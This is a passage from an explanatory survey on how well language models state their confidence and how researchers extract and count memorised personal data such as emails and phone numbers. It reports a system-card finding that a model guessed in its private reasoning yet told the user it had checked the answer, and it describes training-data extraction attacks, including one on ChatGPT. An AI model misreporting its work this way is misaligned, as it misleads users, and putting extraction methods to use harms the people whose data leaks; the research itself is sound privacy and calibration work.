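Tao and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning before an answer, by switching reasoning on and off in models that had already finished training, while Damani and colleagues measured the effect of a training reward. Their findings could both be right, since working through a problem can expose doubts, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't reward the model for stating them. LifeEval may also favour reasoning models, because a model can calculate the probability it needs from what it has learned about lifespans, which it can't do for an obscure birthday.

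Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to use. Michael and colleagues point out that if a model's reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C coming next is close to 1, whether or not C is right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on confidence too. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

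reward = c − (q − c)²

The model earns a point for a right answer and loses the Brier score of its stated confidence. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is:

p² − (p − q)²

If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the model's average reward is 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.70 in all three cases. When the model states the true probability *p*, its average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

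*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty has to be bounded. If Damani and colleagues had used logarithmic loss instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The same would be true whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. With the Brier score, an answer with probability *p* of being right, given with confidence *p*, earns *p*² on average, so a deliberately wrong answer never does better.

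The formula guarantees good calibration only for a model that fully optimises the reward on the training questions, so calibration on other questions has to be tested. Damani and colleagues found that calibration improved substantially on datasets both like and unlike those used in training, with no loss of accuracy. Their method also outperformed separate classifiers trained to assign confidence scores afterwards. The improvement on unfamiliar questions is encouraging because confidence methods often fail on them, as the predictions trained by Kadavath and colleagues did.

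The reward has two limitations. It requires questions with known answers, so errors in the answer key would train the model to state the wrong confidence. It also gives the model no reason to abstain. If the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong, that response scores at most 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence. A developer who wants fewer false answers still needs a confidence threshold or a penalty for errors.

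### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely published calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model answers the questions and states its confidence in each answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

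When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025, according to Scale AI's page for the test, the most accurate model scored 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50 points. On the leaderboard as updated after September 2026, the top model scores 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39 points.

Part of this improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy, because a model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy. The last column of the table gives this figure for some of the models in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, which lists Scale AI's results from May 2026.

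| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of these models, but its calibration error was only slightly lower than if it had claimed certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro was much better calibrated and slightly less accurate. The model now second on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini's, and a calibration error of only 20, so questions this hard do not always lead to high calibration errors.

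These errors probably overstate how overconfident the models are in everyday use. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, which favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. The answer key also has faults. Wikipedia reports an independent estimate that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, which the test's organisers partly confirmed. Those subjects make up about 18% of the test, so if the estimate holds for all their questions, roughly 5% of the whole key is wrong. A model that confidently gives the correct answer to one of these questions is marked wrong, so it looks overconfident.

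Newer models are already far more accurate. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% correctly. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points even if it always stated 100% confidence, so testers will need to compare calibration errors with this baseline to tell whether the confidence estimates themselves have improved.

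### When Claude Opus 5 was unsure but sounded certain

A model may also express doubt in its reasoning and leave that doubt out of the answer. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarised the transcripts, then summarised the summaries, to identify recurring and unusual behaviour. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the notable claims.

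In one case, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it didn't analyse the folds. It guessed that B was the usual answer to this kind of puzzle and chose B because the pattern wasn't clear. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as though it had checked. Most cases involved mathematics. More rarely, the final answer differed from the one in the reasoning. When asked how likely some code was to compile, for example, the model repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning and then answered 0.82 without explanation.

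This is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but it doesn't measure calibration. Anthropic compared the answers with the reasoning rather than comparing stated confidence with accuracy, and B may have been right. The system card gives no rate for the behaviour, and training tasks may differ from users' requests. The method would also miss any doubts that the model didn't write down in its reasoning.

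Anthropic's staff and outside users who tried Claude Opus 5 before its release also reported that it made overconfident claims and later retracted them. Yet the model achieved nearly the maximum score on Anthropic's own overconfidence test, which checks whether a model reads the documentation for an unfamiliar command-line tool before running a command. A model that is careful with commands can evidently still give overconfident answers, and Anthropic says it plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

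### Knowing when to abstain

The same system card shows that a more accurate model can abstain less often. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, the newer model answered about 17 more questions in every 100, and about 65% of those extra answers were right.

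Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is one point, the extra answers add 5 points per 100 questions (11 − 6). If it is three, they lose 7 (11 − 18), and the older model, which answers fewer questions, scores higher.

Calibration studies rarely test the choice between answering and abstaining, because they usually require an answer to every question. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. Models do worse on tests that score abstention, as Kalai and colleagues showed in their experiment with high stated penalties.

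## How is memorised personal data extracted and counted?

Tests of memorised personal data measure extraction, which means getting a model to output text from its training data. The results depend heavily on what the questioner already has.

### What the questioner already has

Researchers use three main tests:

| Test | What the questioner has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding text | The training text that came just before the detail | Ines Halvorsen's email signature, up to "Tel:" |
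| Name | The person's name | "The phone number of Ines Halvorsen is" |
| Generic request | Only the format of the detail | An email header with every field blank |

The text that preceded the personal data in training is the strongest cue, because the model processed the same words in the same order. Researchers therefore use it to estimate how much a model has stored, but it is a poor guide to what a stranger could find out. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, point out that if the training data is public, someone who has found the preceding text can read on to the personal data. Prompting with a person's name is closer to a real threat against that person. A generic request can expose anyone in the training data, but the questioner can't choose whom.

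Huang and colleagues ran the first two tests on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Both tests used the same 3,238 people, whose email addresses appear in a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. Given the 200 tokens before each address, the model reproduced 285 addresses, or 8.8%. Given four short prompts that contained only the person's name, it reproduced 0, 1, 1 and 40 addresses, so the best rate was 1.2%.

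The prompt that recovered 40 addresses imitated the header of a forwarded email. It differed from the prompt that recovered none only in having some extra header text at the start. That text shouldn't matter much to a model that has linked each name to an address. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-Neo had memorised many addresses but was poor at association, their term for connecting an address with its owner. They warn that larger models may be better at association.

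A questioner may also have details about other people. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that included other people's names and addresses, or training text about someone else. With these prompts and repeated queries, extraction rates rose to as much as five times the single-query rate. They also found that the 3,333 people in the usual Enron test set share only 404 email domains, so an example address could give the model the domain of the address it was being tested on. To avoid this, they kept one person per domain.

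The terms vary between papers. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses "extraction" only for tests where the questioner has no training text. It calls the test "reconstruction" when the questioner has a training sentence with the detail blanked out, and "inference" when the questioner also has a list of candidates that includes the right one.

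The amount of personal data that can be extracted depends heavily on the exact wording of the text before it. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the 200 tokens before various personal details. It reproduced 726 of 4,695 email addresses. When they paraphrased the text in English, the models they tested reproduced about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. With faithful translations into four other languages, GPT-J retained 15% to 17% of its email matches, while Qwen2.5 7B, a model trained on many languages, retained 59% to 69%.

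Nazare and colleagues write that Twitter handles leaked at far higher rates than phone numbers, both in English and in translation. For GPT-J, their figures support this only for the translations. With French prompts, it reproduced 4.7% of the handles and 0.6% of the phone numbers. With the original English text, it reproduced 11% of the handles (1,020 of 9,005) and 17% of the phone numbers (495 of 3,000).

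### Is it really a phone number?

Testers need a program to find personal data before they can count it, and such programs make mistakes. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote a detector for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They ran it on the Pile, a public collection of text used to train many open models. Of the 1,000 detections they checked by hand, only 483 were correct.

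Phone numbers were the hardest to detect, with only about 30% of the detections correct. The detector flagged about 1.28 million US phone numbers without a country code in the Pile, and Subramani and colleagues estimate that about 278,000 of these are real. Without the manual check, false alarms would have distorted the extraction rate. One false alarm was 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of computer integer can hold, which starts with the Dallas area code. A model can easily reproduce this number because it is common in computer code.

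Detectors also miss real details. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many, because people would have had to read whole documents full of private information. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a review of plans to anonymise Google search data, gives examples of missed details. The detector suppressed rare email addresses in the standard format, but a search for irregular ones, such as those with spaces around the @ sign, returned thousands of Gmail addresses. Phone numbers caused similar trouble because people split the digits into groups of different lengths.

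Subramani and colleagues then gave Pythia 6.9B, another open model, the text that preceded each of the 483 real details. It reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly. Their percentages imply 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers. The phone number rate is about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%, well below the 17% for GPT-J. But this test used a different model, at most 80 tokens of preceding text instead of 200, and a sample drawn from academic papers, dialogue and other sources as well as web pages.

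### Separating real addresses from invented ones

A model can invent a string that has the right format for an email address, so its output needs a further check. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) counted both real and invented strings in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, an ablation study (one that changes one factor at a time). They tested seven open models trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails. Their answer key listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers found in both the original Enron collection and the Pile's version of it.

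Makhlouf and colleagues ran each type of prompt three times on each model, with 5,000 prompts per run. They searched the output for strings in the right format, counted each distinct string once, and looked it up in the answer key. The table gives the average number of real Enron details that GPT-J produced per run.

| Prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank email header | 374 | 76 |
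| Sentence leading up to a contact detail | 114 | 59 |
| First 12 words of a training email | 413 | 180 |

The blank headers contained no text from any real email, yet they recovered about as many addresses as the openings of real emails did. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that the headers worked because they resemble the start of emails in the training data. For phone numbers, using real training text more than doubled the number recovered.

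The 374 known Enron addresses made up 7.5% of the 4,963 address-like strings that GPT-J produced per run. A single run exposed 0.4% of the known addresses in the answer key.

Counting every string that looked like an email address or phone number would have exaggerated the leak about 60-fold. Given sentences leading up to a contact detail, GPT-Neo 1.3B produced an average of 1,632 distinct strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were in the answer key. It also produced 939 that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were in the key. The model may have guessed even a verified address rather than memorised it, since many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com.

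### One likeliest output or many samples?

A tester also has to decide how many attempts the model gets. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, define a string s as extractable if there is a prompt c for which s is the model's likeliest continuation:

s = arg max P(s′ | c)

Here s′ stands for every string of the same length. Comparing them all would take too much computation, so testers usually run greedy decoding once and check whether the output matches.

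This yes-or-no test can miss text that a model would readily produce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 50-token target. Greedy decoding produced the first 36 tokens correctly. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output was wrong. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole target in one attempt, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

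Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of extracting a target within a given number of attempts. If one sample produces the target with probability q, all n independent samples miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To reach a probability of at least p, the tester needs:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose a prompt makes a model produce Ines's phone number in 2% of samples, while greedy decoding gives a different number. The usual test checks only the greedy output, so it would record no extraction. But the chance of her number appearing at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, in 100 samples, and about 95% in 149. Someone could then try calling the sampled numbers to find hers.

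The tester can calculate q without generating those samples, by running the model on the prompt followed by the true number and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the number's tokens. These probabilities must reflect the sampling settings that users get. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in an order other than left to right.

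Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, using the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the targets with greedy decoding and at most 9.04% with sampling. They sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a target with any token outside the top 40 could never appear.

The choice of method can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate with sampling, at any number of attempts. The greedy rate may overstate the risk from someone who asks only once or twice. If extraction means at least a 50% chance of producing the target, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 samples to match its greedy rate.

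More attempts also make a lucky match more likely. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails that were not in the training data. When they required only a 10% chance of success, the model produced almost none of these emails until the number of samples passed 50,000. This suggests that lucky matches are rare for 50-token passages, but they can still be common for short details. A model that picked a birthday at random each time would have about a 94% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,000 samples.

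### From GPT-2 to a deployed chatbot

Before 2020, researchers had extracted training data only from small models, mostly under artificial conditions. Carlini and colleagues showed that it was possible with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages:

1. They generated 600,000 passages, some without a prompt and some from short pieces of web text.
2. They ranked the passages by signs of memorisation. One sign was that GPT-2 gave a passage a high probability even though a file-compression program could not shrink it much.
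3. They selected 1,800 candidates and searched the web for exact matches.
4. OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" confirmed 604 of the candidate passages generated by GPT-2 as memorised. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The 34% success rate applies to candidates chosen because they looked memorised, so it does not mean that a third of GPT-2's output came from its training data.

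Lukas and colleagues extracted personal data from GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They had all the training texts, so they could check which extracted details were real. They generated about 4 million tokens without a prompt from GPT-2 Large, the second-largest version, fine-tuned on court cases. The output contained 23% of the personal details in the training texts (recall), and 30% of the personal details in the output were real ones from those texts (precision). Precision was 50% after the first 500,000 tokens, so generating more text revealed more real details but also a larger share of false ones.

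Lukas and colleagues excluded any details that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning. This removes details such as celebrities' names, but also the names of private people who share them. Both percentages depend on the programs that tagged the personal details. Lukas and colleagues cite tests on medical records in which such programs found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers.

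Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 Turbo. It seemed to have memorised almost nothing when they used the usual methods, but they found an unusual kind of prompt that disrupted its normal behaviour and sometimes made it output training text. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. They reported the problem to OpenAI and gave it 90 days to respond before publishing.

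OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues combined several public collections of web text into a single nine-terabyte dataset. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in this dataset. To choose this length, they checked news articles written after the collections were made, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that figure.

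They also examined 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained details that appeared in the collection. Among outputs with anything that looked like personal data, the share was 85.8%. These matches are weaker evidence of memorisation than a 50-token match, because the details included names and birthdays, which are short enough to match by coincidence. The 85.8% share is much higher than the 7.5% for GPT-J's blank headers, but Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against Enron data, so a real address from elsewhere in the Pile would have counted as unverified.

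### Why the counts are lower bounds

A count of extracted sequences is a lower bound on what the model has memorised, provided the matches are not lucky guesses, because testers can try only some prompts and take a limited number of samples. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 590,000 distinct 50-token sequences from the first billion tokens that GPT-J generated. After 500 times as much output, the total was more than 30 million.

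A different prompt can also reveal text that an earlier one missed. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorised passages by prompting GPT-2 with short pieces of web text. None of the passages appeared reliably when they reused the same short prompts, but nearly all did when they gave the model everything that came before the memorised part.

Training a model to behave as a chatbot can hide memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the chatbot all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% exactly, while a related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. An outside tester who only prompted the chatbot with preceding text would have missed nearly all of this memorised text.

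A rate is a lower bound only for the kind of data tested. The Enron emails contain many repeated signatures and quoted replies, so a rate measured on them could be higher or lower than the rate for medical records or web forums. Hayes and colleagues similarly note that they did not design their sample to represent the whole training set.

Verification is hardest when the developer keeps the training data secret. An outsider can compare the output with public collections or search the web, but both can miss real matches, so an unsuccessful search doesn't show that a model invented a phone number. Nasr and colleagues checked 494 of ChatGPT's outputs both ways and found 70 in their nine-terabyte collection and 150 through Google. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce content that its authors or hosts had since removed from the web, which they could confirm only because Google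 still had copies.

A successful search isn't conclusive either, because the page may not have been in the training data. Nazare and colleagues argue that the Llama and Qwen models probably processed at least some of the tested web pages, because the models completed hundreds of the details correctly, but the developers have not confirmed whether they used those pages. A correct completion is convincing evidence when the address is unusual, but much less so when it can be guessed from the person's name and employer. A developer could check by searching its own training data, as OpenAI did for GPT-2.

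## How much of the personal data that models produce is memorised rather than guessed?

A model can produce a person's correct email address by guessing, since many addresses combine the owner's name with a common domain. Deleting every record of Ines Halvorsen from the training data would stop a model from reproducing her phone number from memory, but the model could still guess ines.halvorsen@gmail.com.

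Researchers disagree about how much of the personal data that models produce is memorised. In 2026, three studies gave models the text that came just before personal details in their training data. Subramani and colleagues counted every exact match as memorised. Luo and colleagues argued that most such matches are guesses based on the prompt. Maricato, in *Leak It*, added a check against one kind of guess and still found that a model leaked details from one document in six.

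### A high rate with no control for guessing

Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6% of Subramani and colleagues' 483 hand-checked details, but the partial matches suggest that some of these may be guesses. The model got the username right for 26% of email addresses, the domain for 31%, and both for 20%. It could have inferred some usernames from a name in the text, and some domains from an employer's name. Among the 61 phone numbers without a country code, it got the area code right for 12 and the whole number for two. A town mentioned nearby often indicates the area code.

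The model with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.3% of the email addresses, while the one with 6.9 billion reproduced 19.6%. This is consistent with larger models memorising more, but they are probably also better at guessing.

### Measuring how much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues tested three models from the mGPT family on text in 32 languages. For each email address or phone number, they measured its overlap with the prompt:

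overlap = length of the longest run of characters found in both / length of the detail

They first put everything in lower case and removed spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they dropped the ending, such as ".com", calculated the overlap for the username and the domain separately, and averaged the two, weighted by length.

Suppose the prompt is "name: Ines Halvorsen, email:" and the right answer is ines.halvorsen@gmail.com. All 13 letters of the username appear in the prompt, so its overlap is 1. The domain, "gmail", shares the four letters "mail" with the word "email", so its overlap is 4/5. The overlap for the address is:

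(13 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 18 = 0.94

Luo and colleagues repeatedly found values close to 0.94 for English prompts of this kind, as one would expect if the models were mostly building Gmail addresses from names.

For phone numbers, the overlap is based only on the digits. In the earlier example, Ines's number was 555-0142, and the prompt gave her employer's switchboard number, 555-0100, and her extension, 42. The longest run of digits that her number shares with the prompt is "55501", so the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

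The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses (527) and 0.23% of the phone numbers (118) when given the 100 tokens before each one. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero for both.

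The detailed results still include a few low-overlap successes, such as a Belarusian email address with an overlap of 0 and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. These are the best candidates for real memorisation by this model.

Excluding high-overlap cases removes guesses, but it also removes any memorised address that contains its owner's name. Overlap can also come from text that wouldn't help anyone guess the address. With the same prompt, ih1984@gmail.com has an overlap of 0.45, nearly all of it from the word "email", although nobody could work out that username from Ines's name. A low success rate below the threshold therefore shows that the model rarely reproduces details without help from the prompt, but not that every success above the threshold was a guess.

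Luo and colleagues have better evidence for that claim. They repeated the test on 16,826 records whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model succeeded about as often on these unseen addresses as on addresses from its training data. If it had memorised many of the training addresses, it should have done better on those. The comparison can't exclude a small amount of memorisation, because with a success rate near 1%, chance could hide a difference of about 0.2 percentage points. But it suggests that most of this model's correct email addresses were guesses.

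### Names, generic requests and membership tests

Luo and colleagues also prompted the 13-billion-parameter model with only a person's name, or with the name and one other detail. Six such prompts per person, in the person's language, produced 172 correct email addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, whose usernames had an average overlap of 0.95 with the person's name. The model had also reproduced only three of the 172 addresses from the preceding text.

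With English prompts for every language, the number of correct addresses rose to 307, mostly because of extra Gmail addresses. Luo and colleagues suggest that the word "email" may make the model more likely to produce "gmail".

The same prompts, in the person's language, produced only 12 correct phone numbers. All were Russian, and in each case the prompt included the person's email address, which contained the digits of the phone number.

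Generic requests, such as "Please list some personal email addresses", contained no personal details for the model to copy. From 20,000 responses per language for each type of detail, it produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Luo and colleagues call the leak negligible, and some of the email addresses were generic ones starting with "info@" or "service@". The published rates, 0.29% for email addresses and 0.28% for phone numbers, seem to be shares of all the strings the model generated in the right format, which would mean about 740,000 phone-like strings. With that many strings, some of the phone numbers probably matched by chance. Checking the output against a list of real numbers from outside the training data would show how many.

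Their last test was membership inference, which is used to estimate whether a text was in the training data. Eight methods had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, close to chance. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because such tests have flaws. Maricato found that membership tests based on sampled text added no significant information to a classifier that never queried the model, even though Pythia models could reproduce exact personal details.

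### "Leak It" and the mismatched prompt

Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. For each one, he gave Pythia models the text just before the detail and sampled 32 continuations. He then repeated the test using text unrelated to the detail. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the detail after the original text and not after the unrelated text.

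Pythia 6.9B leaked details from 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%, with a 95% interval of 13.6% to 20.1%. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. Without the mismatched-prompt control, the model reproduced 26.7% of the email addresses, so the control removed about a fifth of those successes.

The rate rose with model size, from 5.6% for the model with 410 million parameters to 8.4% at 1 billion, 12.8% at 2.8 billion and 16.6% at 6.9 billion. It was also much higher when the preceding text was code, markup or configuration files:

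| Model | Code and similar text (95 documents) | Prose (405 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 35.8% | 12.1% |

Maricato also compared two versions of Pythia 2.8B, one trained on the ordinary Pile and one on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Their leak rates were 12.8% and 14.0% respectively. Before the control was applied, both models reproduced the same 77 details, the ordinary model reproduced another nine, and the deduplicated model another 13. This difference between the models is well within chance.

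The result doesn't show that deduplication is useless, because a test on 500 documents could miss a fall of a few percentage points. Deduplication also shrank the Pile from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but both models trained on about 300 billion, so the deduplicated model went through its data about one and a half times. And if many of the correct details were guesses, removing duplicates would make little difference to them.

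### What a mismatched prompt can't rule out

The mismatched prompt identifies details that a model produces in almost any context, such as a very common email address, but it doesn't rule out inference from a name. Suppose the right prompt is Ines's email signature and the mismatched prompt is a page about gardening. A model that builds her address from her name will produce it after the signature but not after the gardening page, which doesn't contain her name. Maricato's method would count this guess as a leak. It would also count her phone number as a leak if the model had copied most of it from a fax number in the signature.

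Maricato argues that an identifier from outside the training data "cannot be reproduced by chance". Luo and colleagues' test on unseen email addresses contradicts this, at least for addresses that resemble the prompt. A model with a 5% chance of guessing an address on each attempt has an 81% chance of producing it at least once in 32 samples.

Another part of *Leak It* does compare training documents with unseen ones, but for ordinary text rather than personal details. Maricato measured how much of each document's next passage Pythia 2.8B could reproduce. For code from GitHub, the average was 0.71 for training documents and 0.27 for unseen ones, which is good evidence of memorisation. For Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers, the two averages differed by less than 0.02. This small difference makes the 12.1% rate for prose harder to interpret without the same comparison for personal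 details. It doesn't show that those details were guesses, since a model may memorise an address and little else on the page.

### Why are the rates so far apart?

| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Maricato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Pythia 6.9B | mGPT, 13B | Pythia 6.9B |
| Training data | The Pile | mC4, multilingual web text | The Pile |
| Details tested | 483 | About 50,000 of each type | 500 |
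| Preceding text | Up to 80 tokens | 100 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Attempts | One, greedy | One, greedy | 32 samples |
| Control for guessing | None | Overlap with the prompt, and unseen addresses | Mismatched prompt |
| What counts as success | Exact match | Exact match within 15 new tokens | Exact match in any sample, and none after the mismatched prompt |
| Email addresses | 19.6% | 1.08% | 26.7% before the control, 21.3% after |
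| Phone numbers | 4.2% | 0.23% | 9.5% after the control |

The controls for guessing can't explain most of the gap, because the rates were already far apart before any were applied. The number of samples can't explain it either, because Subramani and colleagues made a single greedy attempt, as Luo and colleagues did, and still found a rate for email addresses 18 times as high. The prompts were similar in length, and those of Luo and colleagues were slightly longer. Language doesn't explain the gap either, since the largest mGPT model reproduced only 21 of about 2,000 email addresses in English, or roughly 1%. The limit of 15 new tokens may have cut off some long addresses, but probably not enough to matter much.

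The mGPT model divides its capacity among 61 languages, which may leave less room for details from any one page. Some of the training text in the Pile is duplicated. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that the dataset contains several copies of the Enron emails, and Maricato describes code as its most heavily duplicated content.

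The measured rate also depends on the choice of test examples, even for a single model. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-J, which was also trained on the Pile, reproduced 0.95% of the Enron email addresses. It reproduced 15.5% of the addresses in Nazare and colleagues' test, which used web pages from the Pile. Differences between Enron emails and web pages can't fully explain this gap, because Huang and colleagues found that GPT-Neo, a smaller model trained on the same data, reproduced 8.8% of Enron addresses. Luo and colleagues' percentages imply a sample of about 35,000 addresses, compared with 3,238 in Huang and colleagues' test, so the two samples must differ considerably.

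Overlap also differs less between GPT-J's successes and failures. It averaged 0.77 for successes and 0.55 for failures, compared with 0.90 and 0.50 for the largest mGPT model. Prompts that revealed the answer therefore seem to explain less of what GPT-J produced.

### Changing the words but keeping the names

Nazare and colleagues' paraphrased prompts come closer to separating memory from inference, because the language model that wrote them was told to keep names, dates, web addresses and phone numbers word for word. A model that guesses from a name, or copies a phone number from a similar one, should mostly give the same answer after paraphrasing, but one that relies on a memory triggered by the exact wording may not.

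| Prompt given to GPT-J | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original English text | 726 | 495 |
| English paraphrase | 226 | 50 |
| French translation | 121 | 18 |

The paraphrases removed 69% of the correct email addresses and 90% of the correct phone numbers. If paraphrasing does not remove correct guesses, at most about a third of the correct email addresses and a tenth of the correct phone numbers were guesses.

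A paraphrase could also reduce the count by removing the words that lead up to a phone number, such as "Tel:". The French translations help test this explanation, because the translator had to keep the original structure and formatting. GPT-J still produced a phone number for 1,547 of the 3,000 French prompts, so those prompts evidently still indicated that one should come next, but only 18 of the numbers were right. GPT-J was trained mainly on English, so it may also be worse at using clues in French, but copying digits should depend little on the language.

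These results make it unlikely that GPT-J guessed most of the phone numbers. They are less conclusive for email addresses, because a paraphrase can move a name further from where the address belongs, which makes the address harder to guess. Overall, the evidence suggests that the mGPT models guessed most of the details they got right, while models trained on the Pile have memorised a substantial number. Nobody has yet measured what share of the email addresses Pythia reproduced was memorised.

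### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Neither side has run the other's controls on its own main models. A joint experiment would test Pythia 6.9B and the largest mGPT model on personal details from their training data and on similar details from text they were not trained on.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show why a memorisation test needs unseen text for comparison. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 50 tokens from Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten. It did so for 7.54% of 5,000 passages from its training data. For 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training data ended, they put the rate at 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Email addresses and phone numbers are usually much closer to ten tokens than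 to 50, so this comparison matters more for tests of personal data than for tests of long passages.

An invented example shows how the three studies' methods could give different answers for the same model. Suppose testers have 2,000 email addresses from the training data and 2,000 similar ones from unseen text, and the model reproduces these numbers:

| Overlap with the prompt | Training addresses | Unseen addresses |
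|---|---|---|
| High (1,000 of each) | 300 | 200 |
| Low (1,000 of each) | 50 | 0 |

Under Subramani and colleagues' method, 350 of the 2,000 training addresses, or 17.5%, would count as memorised. Maricato's method would give the same figure if none of the addresses appeared after a mismatched prompt. Keeping only low-overlap cases, as Luo and colleagues did, would give 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Subtracting the successes on unseen addresses gives 100 + 50 = 150 of the 2,000, or 7.5%. This is the best estimate of how much the training records added to what the model could guess.

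The experiment would need these parts:

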